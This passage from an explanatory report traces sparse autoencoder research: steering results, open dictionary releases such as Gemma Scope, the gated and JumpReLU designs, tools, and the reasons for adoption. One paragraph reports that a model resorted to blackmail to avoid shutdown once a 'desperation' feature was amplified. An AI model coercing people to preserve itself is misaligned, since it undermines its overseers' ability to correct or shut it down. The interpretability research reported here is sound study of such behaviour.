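Later work recovered much of the lost performance by choosing latents for their effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most latents in Gemma 2 either reflect the input or affect the output, and few do both. One latent in an early layer activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it has no useful effect, and eventually the model starts repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

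They amplify a latent after the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the tokens its direction should promote become more likely. This test takes one run of the model and needs no labelled examples of the concept. On AxBench's concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only the latents that did well on this test raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other.

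Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, and it is one relative to AxBench's published scores. But their own latents scored well above those published scores even before filtering, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was inconsistent. Filtering raised scores by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other over their unfiltered scores. They also compared the latents that passed the filter with other methods' averages over all the concepts. The remaining concepts may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show how the other methods would have scored on them.

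Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They clamped the best matches, choosing a strength for each one separately, and came close to LoRA's AxBench score but did not match prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these labels than on the old ones, which suggests that simple tags make the task easier for every method. Because the procedure needs a labelled dataset, it loses part of the appeal of autoencoders. They regard steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

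Results on narrower tasks vary. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) found that steering with a single reasoning latent outperformed difference in means on mathematical problems and matched it on following instructions. Steering at a constant strength often made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other latents' directions surround a latent's own partly predicts how strongly one must steer with it. In one of their models, though, this predicted only whether a latent would steer at all.

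Anthropic returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026). The paper began with two features that both seemed to represent green, taken from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

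To test whether a feature's connections to later features generally help identify which feature steers the model, they assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. Only one feature in each group steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates and received a score, where 0 means the right feature always came first and guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the text that activates each feature, the usual basis for a description, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the tokens that each feature directly promotes and its connections to later features, the score improved to 0.355.

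Goel and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. They also tried the approach on several features for desperation, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when turned up.

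## Which dictionaries were released openly, and how were they built?

Since late 2023, several groups have published downloadable dictionaries for open language models. Google DeepMind released the most complete sets. Gemma Scope, from July 2024, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Anthropic did not release its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did not release those it built for GPT-4.

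### From GPT-2 to Llama

At first, people who wanted to use a dictionary usually had to train one themselves. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, shared 12 dictionaries they had trained for their own project, along with the training code. The dictionaries covered the MLP layers of the smallest Pythia model in two widths. Marks called them "decent, but not amazing". The sparsity penalty for the wider ones was too strong and left fewer than a quarter of the latents alive. Some of the narrower ones had the opposite problem. Many of their latents fired very often and improved the reconstruction but seemed to have no meaning. When Marks deleted the 2,041 most frequently active latents from one of these, the average number active per token fell from 175 to just under 40, and the score for preserving the model's predictions fell from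 90% to 78%.

GPT-2 small became the usual test case. OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small* covered its MLP layers in December 2023. On 2 February 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) added a dictionary of 24,576 latents for the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. Replacing the real activations with a dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

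Bloom's dictionaries were also cheap to train, taking about three hours each on 300 million tokens. A week earlier, training one with 50,000 latents on a billion tokens had taken 20 hours and about $10 of computing. Bloom first credited the speed largely to the extra loss term for dead latents that Anthropic had described in January. Within a day, someone pointed out a bug in the code for that term. Bloom later tested the dictionaries and found that they were still good, but that making them smaller had also reduced the number of dead latents.

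OpenAI released a second set of GPT-2 dictionaries on 6 June, along with its TopK design, training code and an online viewer. The research group EleutherAI then released *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) for a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. It went online before training had finished, with one layer complete and early checkpoints for the rest. In October, *Llama Scope* (2024) provided 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths at each of four points in all 32 layers.

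| Date | Release | Language model | Where in the model | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late 2023 | Marks and Mueller | Pythia, 70 million parameters | MLP outputs, all 6 layers | 8,192 and 32,768 |
| February 2024 | Bloom | GPT-2 small | residual stream, all 12 layers | 24,576 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small | several points per layer | up to 131,072 |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | residual stream | about 131,000 |
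| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | three points in every layer of the 2B and 9B models | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | four points in all 32 layers | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | three points in every layer, plus other designs | about 16,000 to 1 million |

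Individuals and small groups have also published sets of dictionaries. The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, for example, has a dictionary of 18,432 latents for each of the 30 layers of a very small model, with no dead latents.

### Gated autoencoders

Google DeepMind developed two new designs in 2024 before it trained Gemma Scope. Both address shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make latents too weak. In a plain autoencoder, a single number both decides whether a latent is active and sets its strength. The penalty is useful for the decision but distorts the strength. The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes the two separately and multiplies them:

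f(x) = 1[W_g(x − b_d) + b_g > 0] × ReLU(W_m(x − b_d) + b_m)

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the strength, which matters only when the gate is 1. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive part of the gate's input. The penalty alone would train the gates to close, but not when to open. An extra loss term therefore penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from those same positive values. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that values shrunk by the penalty can't distort the dictionary.

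The second encoder adds only two numbers per latent, a scale and an offset, because each latent's gate and strength use the same encoder direction. The extra loss term makes each training step take 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the plain L1 autoencoders 50% larger dictionaries to keep the comparison fair.

In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated design typically needed half as many active latents as the plain one for a comparable reconstruction, and its reconstructions no longer came out too small. Latents from the two designs were about equally easy to interpret. Raters, all authors or colleagues, judged whether 342 latents from two models were interpretable, mostly without knowing which design each came from. On a scale where "no" was 0, "maybe" was 1 and "yes" was 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

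### JumpReLU

Because the gate and the strength share a direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary one with a different activation function. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built the next design directly on that function, called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the encoder's value for a latent, and θ is a positive threshold learned separately for each latent. Suppose z is 2.0 when a feature is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets the 0.3 through. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.3 would remove it but also reduce the 2.0 to 1.7. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 without changing the 2.0. Unlike TopK, a threshold also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

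The loss penalises the number of active latents, written ‖f(x)‖₀, instead of their sum:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The difficulty is training the threshold. For any one activation, a tiny change in θ almost always changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all the data, however, the loss changes smoothly, because raising θ turns off a gradually growing share of weak activations. The slope of this average is

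slope = (I − λ) p

where p is how densely the values of z cluster at the threshold, and I is how much a latent that is only just active reduces the squared error, on average. If I is less than λ, such a latent isn't worth its penalty and training raises the threshold. If I is greater, training lowers it.

Suppose λ = 0.2 and a latent's direction matches the activation exactly. When z is 0.5, turning the latent on reduces the squared error by 0.5², or 0.25, which is more than the penalty of 0.2. When z is 0.4, the reduction is only 0.16, which is less than the penalty. The threshold therefore settles at √0.2, about 0.45, and any z above it keeps its full value.

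In practice, training estimates the slope from each batch using only the values of z that fall in a narrow window around θ. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow, because it contains too few values, and biased if it is too wide. Programmers can implement this with a straight-through estimator, which uses a made-up derivative for the jump.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than the gated design at the same sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK. It also takes less compute to train than either. *Jumping Ahead* does not compare JumpReLU with the plain L1 design, so the evidence that it improves on plain L1 is indirect, and rests on the gated design having done so earlier. Human raters found randomly chosen latents from the JumpReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents than the gated design that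 are active on over 10% of tokens. These tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained dictionaries on one layer of a large model, but researchers need dictionaries at every layer to follow a computation from one layer to the next. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders at three points in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

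| Gemma 2 model | Latents, at all three points in every layer | Latents, in the residual stream at selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 | up to about 1 million |
| 9B, 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 | up to about 1 million |
| 27B, 46 layers | none | 131,072, at three layers |
| 9B, chat version | none | 16,384 and 131,072, at three layers |

A set of 408 dictionaries covers every layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each at different levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000 autoencoders. They count more than 30 million latents in the main release, although many probably overlap. For one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, they also trained a series of dictionaries, each twice the size of the last, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, so that others could study feature splitting.

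The training text came from the same mixture as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. In their tests on other kinds of text, the dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

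Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the project used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B. That figure excludes the computing power used to run the larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations. Activations from a single point in the 9B model took up about 100,000 gigabytes for 8 billion tokens. Storing them saved money because the team wanted to train many autoencoders on the same activations. It calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the language model once more to regenerate them.

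Google DeepMind released the dictionaries under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, even commercially, if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a licence with Google's own terms.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Each group stored its dictionaries in its own format, so researchers needed common software to use them. SAELens, a library maintained by Joseph Bloom and David Chanin, loads published dictionaries, trains new ones and produces summary pages for their latents. The user names a release and a dictionary within it, and the library returns the autoencoder and its settings. Google's download page for one of the Gemma Scope 2 sets includes instructions for loading dictionaries with SAELens, using Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries as the example.

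People who don't want to write code can use Neuronpedia, a website that the engineer Johnny Lin started in the summer of 2023 as a game in which players explained GPT-2's neurons. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin (2025) in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and, with Bloom, rebuilt the site around sparse autoencoders.

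Every latent has its own page, modelled on the browser Anthropic made for its one-layer model. The page shows passages of text that activate the latent, with tokens highlighted by how strongly it activates on them, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. It usually also includes a short description written by a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote these descriptions at launch, and Lin and Bloom admitted that they were "not currently amazing".

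The page also has a box where users can type their own text and see whether the latent activates, which lets them quickly check a description against cases the examples don't cover. Other tools on the site list the latents that respond to a given sentence. Users can also save latents to lists, comment on them, or download the data.

Neuronpedia relaunched in March 2024 with pages for more than 600,000 latents, all from GPT-2 small. When Lin published its code a year later, the site held over 60 million latents, neurons and other units from 11 models. It has since added tools for steering models and tracing computations across layers. The latest additions for GPT-2 small, in November 2026, are a set of the model's ordinary neurons and a method called ICA Lens, neither of which comes from an autoencoder.

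### What outsiders gained

Anthropic's readers could look at the examples it published and, for one day, talk to Golden Gate Claude. They could not run Sonnet's dictionary on their own text, clamp a latent that Anthropic hadn't chosen, or train another method on the same activations, because these require the weights of the dictionary or the language model, and Anthropic released neither. Researchers using Gemma Scope had both sets of weights. AxBench, for example, used Gemma Scope dictionaries in its comparison of steering methods, but only Anthropic could have run a similar test on Sonnet.

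In September 2024, the company Goodfire presented a desktop interface for changing the latents of Llama 3 8B (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*). The interface was easier to use than a set of weights, but less suited to checking how the dictionary had been made. Even with Gemma Scope's open weights, outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly, because Google has not published the text it used to train the dictionaries.

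### Chat data and Gemma Scope 2

The most important omission from Gemma Scope was training data from real conversations. Most of its dictionaries are for base models, which only continue text, while the behaviour that concerns safety researchers mostly occurs in chat models. Lieberum and colleagues did train a few dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but they used ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers rather than the model's own replies.

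Lieberum and colleagues had some evidence that dictionaries trained on the base model would also work for the chat model. When they replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions, the base dictionaries worsened its predictions only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did. But the base dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that chat training mostly changes how much weight a model gives to features it already has, and adds some new features that have little effect on the next token. A dictionary could miss those new features without making the predictions much worse, though they may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

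In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the shortcut had probably been a mistake. Training the existing dictionaries further on real chats made them better at detecting harmful requests, but a much simpler method still worked better. Training new dictionaries entirely on chats had no clear advantage over training the existing ones further.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) followed that recipe, training dictionaries on pretraining text and then fine-tuning a chat version of each. The fine-tuning prompts came from two public collections of conversations, and Gemma 3 wrote the replies. The release covers every layer of the 27B model, up from three in the first Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters (quoted in Open Source For You, *Google DeepMind Open Sources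 Gemma Scope 2*).

McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU but added a penalty for latents that fire too often. A strong penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They also included two kinds of dictionary for studying how layers work together. Transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their latents describe what the layer does as well as what it contains. Crosscoders learn one set of latents for several layers at once, which can capture a feature spread across those layers.

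By this time, Google DeepMind had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about new designs than about using existing ones to trace computations and debug strange behaviour. They listed the effect of fine-tuning on a model's internals as an open question, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used their dictionaries to study it the following May.

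## Why did researchers adopt the method so quickly?

Sparse autoencoders spread quickly because they gave the first convincing results on a problem the field already cared about, and because newcomers could work on them with little money or experience. The two papers of autumn 2023 probably started the surge of interest, and mentoring programmes added to it. The evidence for this is indirect, consisting of dates, participants' later accounts, and how other methods with some of the same advantages fared.

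| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues list dictionary learning as one possible answer to superposition |
| December 2022 | Conjecture tries a sparse autoencoder on a language model, with inconclusive results |
| June 2023 | Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham publish open code |
| September and October 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues, then Bricken and colleagues, publish their papers |
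| February and March 2024 | Bloom releases dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and Neuronpedia relaunches |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team names sparse autoencoders as its main focus |
| May 2024 | Anthropic puts Golden Gate Claude online |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope |

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. A major laboratory had therefore committed to the method within about six months of Anthropic's paper, so developments after April can't explain that decision.

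### A problem that already had a name

Researchers wanted units smaller than whole activations because a model has too many possible internal states to search through, a more basic problem than neurons with mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain that the space of these states grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. People can understand such a space only if it breaks into parts that make sense one at a time. Superposition seemed to prevent researchers from finding such parts.

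Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and worked on both of its main dictionary papers, described the relief in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). For a while, he had thought the field might only be able to explain why its task was intractable. Instead, he said, "a very natural simple technique just works". He thought this had removed a significant part of the risk, though the research might still fail. In the strongest version of the superposition hypothesis, a network is the "shadow" of a much larger and sparser one in which every neuron has a single meaning. For someone who takes that version seriously, a good dictionary gives a first look at the larger network.

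Researchers may have needed both a recognised problem and good results before they adopted the method. By December 2022 the problem had a name and Conjecture had proposed a solution, but only a few people are known to have replicated its work over the next six months. In 2021, Yun and colleagues had found understandable directions in a full transformer, but they presented their method as a way of visualising the model, a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* made the problem prominent in language models. The autumn 2023 papers had both a recognised problem and good results, although they also had other advantages.

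Some researchers had personal reasons to like the approach. For Trenton Bricken, dictionary learning continued an existing line of research. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had worked on brain-inspired sparsity in graduate school and met Anthropic's Tristan Hume by chance at a conference. Bricken also spent time at Berkeley working on sparse coding with Bruno Olshausen, one of its originators.

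### Cheap enough for a student

Logan Smith's post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) shows how little an early project required. Smith trained two dictionaries on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer in the smallest Pythia model. Smith then ranked the latents in one dictionary by how closely they matched a latent in the other and checked the top 70 by eye. The check took about two minutes per latent, or less than two and a half hours in total.

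The low compute requirements explain who could take part better than they explain why researchers chose this method, since other methods that needed as little compute did not spread in the same way. Principal component analysis and independent component analysis run on the same activations, and a difference in means needs only some labelled text. Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT had also taken little compute to train. Finding circuits by hand in small models needed little compute too, and it was popular in 2023 but lost ground as autoencoders spread.

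Researchers wanted to use the method before good open tools were available, and the tools later made it easier for more of them to start. After the September 2023 paper, a commenter on Logan Smith's list of future projects asked whether anyone planned to release dictionaries for open models. Smith had already posted some, with simple training code, but Bloom's set for every layer of GPT-2 small came months later.

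By the summer of 2024, researchers were studying how to reduce the compute needed for training. According to MATS, Anish Mudide, an undergraduate at MIT, published a new design for this purpose called the switch sparse autoencoder.

### Numbers to improve

Smith's list gave newcomers three numbers to lower: the reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and the rise in perplexity caused by the reconstruction. In one experiment, the group trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. At similar sparsity, these autoencoders raised perplexity less but had somewhat higher reconstruction error. Researchers could show a result like this in a single plot, and others could try to improve on it.

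Logan Smith said the three numbers would be a useful proxy until someone found a better measure of interpretability, but acknowledged their limits. For instance, nobody knew whether 20 active latents per token were better than 60.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, later described the appeal of such numbers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalled that in early 2024 the team had "some pretty mediocre metrics", but each was at least "a number and we can try to do better on this". He did not think he had learned much in those six months.

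The April update contains several experiments of this kind. The team tested the extra loss term for dead latents that Anthropic had introduced in January and found that it worked less well than resampling. Multiplying the term by the share of latents that were dead made it competitive. In another experiment, the team kept a trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latent values. They found that dictionaries trained with many active latents were better than those trained with few, even when the search could use only a few. These experiments produced findings about autoencoders, but they don't establish that a dictionary helps anyone understand a model.

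The work was also slower than it appears from the numbers. Google DeepMind's team complained that experiments on language models were slow and had no known correct answer to check results against. The team looked for faster substitutes in toy models, but one kind was hard to build and another was too simple to be informative.

Clear numbers seem to explain what researchers did after adopting autoencoders, such as designing new versions, better than why they adopted them. If numbers had been the main attraction, linear probes should have been at least as popular, because a probe's accuracy on labelled data is easier to interpret than a reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues had also told readers that they had no satisfactory metric.

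### Latents people could see for themselves

A latent is easy to show to someone else. Smith's best example was a latent that responded to dollar signs in LaTeX and, weakly, to "$100 billion tariff". To see whether it was about mathematics, Smith typed new sentences and watched the activation change. The word "sold", which suggests money, reduced it sharply. A reader with no mathematical training can follow that test and see why it is persuasive.

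However, researchers had already displayed neurons in the same way, and neither OpenAI's automated descriptions of GPT-2's neurons nor Neuronpedia's original game started a comparable wave of work. Besides a good display, researchers needed something clearer than neurons to show in it.

Golden Gate Claude was the most persuasive demonstration, but it came a month after Google DeepMind's update, so it can only have widened existing interest. Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control* thought it had drawn some people in for a bad reason. These people wanted a model to do a bit more of something and concluded they needed a sparse autoencoder, when "there are way easier methods".

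### Two papers and a famous laboratory

The two papers of autumn 2023 came out 19 days apart, and Olah mentioned the other group's "very similar results" when describing Anthropic's. There is little sign that this agreement was decisive, although agreement between two teams is a natural reason to trust a new method. Nanda does not mention it in either talk. Several researchers had replicated Conjecture's toy results before either paper appeared, so the agreement cannot explain why those researchers started.

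Anthropic's influence is easier to trace, because Google DeepMind's team modelled its update on Anthropic's monthly notes and worked through their recommendations one by one. From the February notes, the team adopted only a change to one optimiser setting, which sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference. Anthropic's advice influenced what another laboratory tested, even when the tests did not support it.

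Anthropic had earlier backed the SoLU activation function and then moved on from it, so the company's support did not guarantee a method's success. But SoLU's results were mixed, while the October 2023 paper had far more evidence behind it than anything else on dictionary learning. No unknown group published an equally thorough paper, so we can't separate the effect of Anthropic's reputation on adoption from the effect of the evidence.

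### Mentors and students

MATS is a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors for about three months. Its website lists Hoagy Cunningham as the MATS fellow on the paper he wrote with colleagues. But the project began before that summer's programme. Cunningham and Smith had already published their code, and much of the early discussion took place on a chat server run by EleutherAI.

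MATS grew along with the method. About a fifth of its final projects in summer 2023 were in mechanistic interpretability, compared with a third in evaluations and demonstrations (MATS). The following winter it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). Nanda's scholars first took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, which helped decide who could continue (MATS).

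By the summer of 2024, MATS had about 90 scholars. One of them, Adam Karvonen, was in Nanda's group and worked with Can Rager on ways to evaluate sparse autoencoders (MATS's *Adam Karvonen*). Callum McDougall also released a set of exercises on autoencoders, *sae-exercises-mats*, ahead of the course he had written them for, after Nanda and others told him that MATS scholars could use them.

In 2025, Nanda counted 50 junior researchers he had mentored and more than 30 MATS papers he had supervised in three years. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Mentoring on this scale can influence a small field, though not all of this work was on autoencoders.

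In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributed the method's popularity largely to Nanda's "charisma" and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso stayed out of the 2024 wave, working instead on small recurrent networks, which are simple enough to analyse by hand, and got no help from autoencoders. This is an observer's impression, but Garriga-Alonso still thinks the method is promising and so has no obvious motive to explain away its success.

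Career concerns also made the method attractive to students. At the end of the summer 2023 MATS programme, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle, and the topic reliably produced papers. One reader of the programme's report worried that MATS favoured projects with clear feedback and easily recognised results over more speculative ones. MATS disagreed and said its mix of projects reflected its focus on making systems like today's safe. Its organisers later proposed having fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

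Mentoring programmes supply people to work on whatever their mentors find exciting, which helps to explain how many researchers took up the method but not why the mentors were excited by it. Mentoring was probably not the main cause, because the method spread well beyond the mentors' circles to OpenAI, which trained dictionaries for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Did people adopt it because it worked?

By October 2023, the method had achieved one important result, which was that its latents were easier to interpret than neurons. Nobody had yet shown that it was the best tool for a practical task, so people who joined in the following year did so partly because of that result and partly in the hope that the method would prove useful in practice.

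Nanda's own account includes both motives. In early 2024 he thought there was "a decent chance that these things are a really big deal". He then lost faith that a dictionary could recover a model's true concepts, but carried on because an imperfect one might still be useful, a reason he called his "next rationalization" in March 2025. That suggests momentum played a part, though his team had just published disappointing results, which may have affected how he remembered it.

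Teams' actions are better evidence of why they adopted the method than their recollections. Google DeepMind's team made it a lower priority in 2025, after it did poorly on a practical task, even though the team could still improve its numbers. The team must therefore have cared whether the method was useful, so ease was not the only attraction. But if proven usefulness had driven adoption, careful comparisons with simpler methods should have come before the large investments, and most came afterwards. AxBench, for example, appeared six months after Gemma Scope and used its dictionaries.

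In 2024, many experienced researchers considered sparse dictionary learning the most promising method, and a beginner could finish a paper on it. Students could adopt it for both reasons, so their motives are nearly impossible to separate.

Olah defended committing to an idea before knowing whether it is right. People who believed in caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat, were wrong about physics but developed early engines. Olah argued that researchers can similarly learn a lot by assuming a hypothesis is true and pursuing it as far as possible (Lex Fridman Podcast). But this argument depends on different people pursuing different hypotheses, and in 2024 a large part of a small field was pursuing the same one.

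## How much of the field's effort, hiring and money followed?

In 2024, sparse autoencoders were a top priority for at least two of the largest interpretability teams, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The method's share of the whole field's work is uncertain, since nobody seems to have published a count of papers by quarter. Money is even harder to attribute. Goodfire, the main company to build products on sparse autoencoders, has raised $207 million, but it announced $200 million of that after Google DeepMind had lost much of its enthusiasm for the method.

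### What the teams worked on

Google DeepMind's April 2024 update summarised seven pieces of work, six of them on sparse autoencoders, which gives a rough measure of one team's focus. The seventh was about software for saving and editing activations. The team also announced a forthcoming paper on a new autoencoder design.

Even a project on steering vectors, a different method, involved a dictionary. The team broke down steering vectors that other researchers had published in 2023 into latents and found the result easy to interpret. In some cases it could build a better steering vector from latents, but in others it struggled to. The seven summaries are a small sample and cover only what the team chose to write up, so they don't show how it spent its time.

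Templeton and colleagues write that scaling the method had been "a major priority" of Anthropic's interpretability team since the autumn of 2023. Their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has 26 authors. The team had 17 members a month earlier, according to its monthly notes (Anthropic, 2024), so some of the authors must have come from elsewhere in the company or only just joined. An author list is a poor guide to effort, because someone who helped for a week counts the same as someone who worked on the project for a year. The paper marks only two of the 26 as core contributors.

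Because the field is small, the priorities of two teams matter more. Anthropic thought its team of 17 held a significant fraction of the field's jobs. In December 2024, Nanda reviewed the evidence for the method at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS and called it "a big focus" of recent work (*Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Nanda led one of the two teams, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reached a similar judgement a month later.

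### Why the papers are hard to count

The field held its first academic workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024. A count of submissions would be a limited measure of the method's share of the field's work, because they would mostly reflect the response to the two papers of autumn 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* gave the submission deadline as 29 May, eight days after the Sonnet paper came out and a week before OpenAI's paper on GPT-4.

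The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers that were under review elsewhere, and it was non-archival, so authors could still publish their submissions at a conference. A count of papers across several venues would therefore have to exclude duplicates. The organisers also welcomed software, datasets, negative results and position pieces, so some submissions would have no conference counterpart.

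For work from later in 2024, Alice Rigg compiled a public spreadsheet of relevant submissions to ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. Rigg searched for terms such as "mechanistic", "interpretability" and "feature", and skimmed about 4,000 titles. The spreadsheet is a useful reading list but a biased sample, because the search terms also included "sparse" and "sae", and Rigg had not yet searched for other topics such as "grokking" (a delayed jump in a model's performance during training).

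The bias could be large. Suppose 100 submissions are about the insides of neural networks, and 20 of those are about sparse autoencoders. If a search finds all 20 but only 40 of the other 80, the method's share appears to be 20 out of 60, or a third, when it is actually a fifth. Searching by title can also understate the share, since a paper may rely on an autoencoder without naming it in the title.

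MATS reports the share of its projects in mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which sets only an upper limit on the share for sparse autoencoders. The summer 2023 cohort also came too early to show the surge.

None of these sources gives a very reliable percentage. They are consistent with the method making up most of the work at a few teams but a much smaller share of interpretability research as a whole, which also includes many academics who study probes, attribution methods and image models.

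### Jobs and careers

Anthropic advertised jobs on its interpretability team when it announced its results on a one-layer model in October 2023. It hired ten people for the team in 2023, kept hiring in 2024, and expected to grow the team substantially into 2025. If all ten stayed, they made up more than half of the 17 people on the team in April 2024.

Not all of this growth was due to sparse autoencoders. Some of the hiring in 2023 probably came before the October paper, and Anthropic as a whole was expanding quickly. The results may have helped the team argue for more posts, and they created work for new staff, since scaling the method to Sonnet was largely an engineering project.

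Author lists show where a few researchers who worked on the method went next. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper, was among Anthropic's authors by May 2024. Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises on autoencoders that MATS scholars used, also appears on the Sonnet paper. By March 2025 he was on Google DeepMind's author list, and later that year he was first author of *Gemma Scope 2*. Tom McGrath, who had founded Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, left the company to become Goodfire's chief scientist.

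These cases suggest that employers saw some value in experience with dictionary learning. They are weak evidence of how often that experience led to a job, because people who spent a year on autoencoders and then left the field don't appear on later author lists.

### Goodfire

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools for understanding and changing AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, previously founded the recruiting company RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the founding engineer.

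| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Stated purpose | Did Goodfire mention sparse autoencoders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | hiring and core technology | no |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | research and the Ember platform | yes, among its researchers' past achievements |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | a platform for designing models, scientific discovery and basic research | no |

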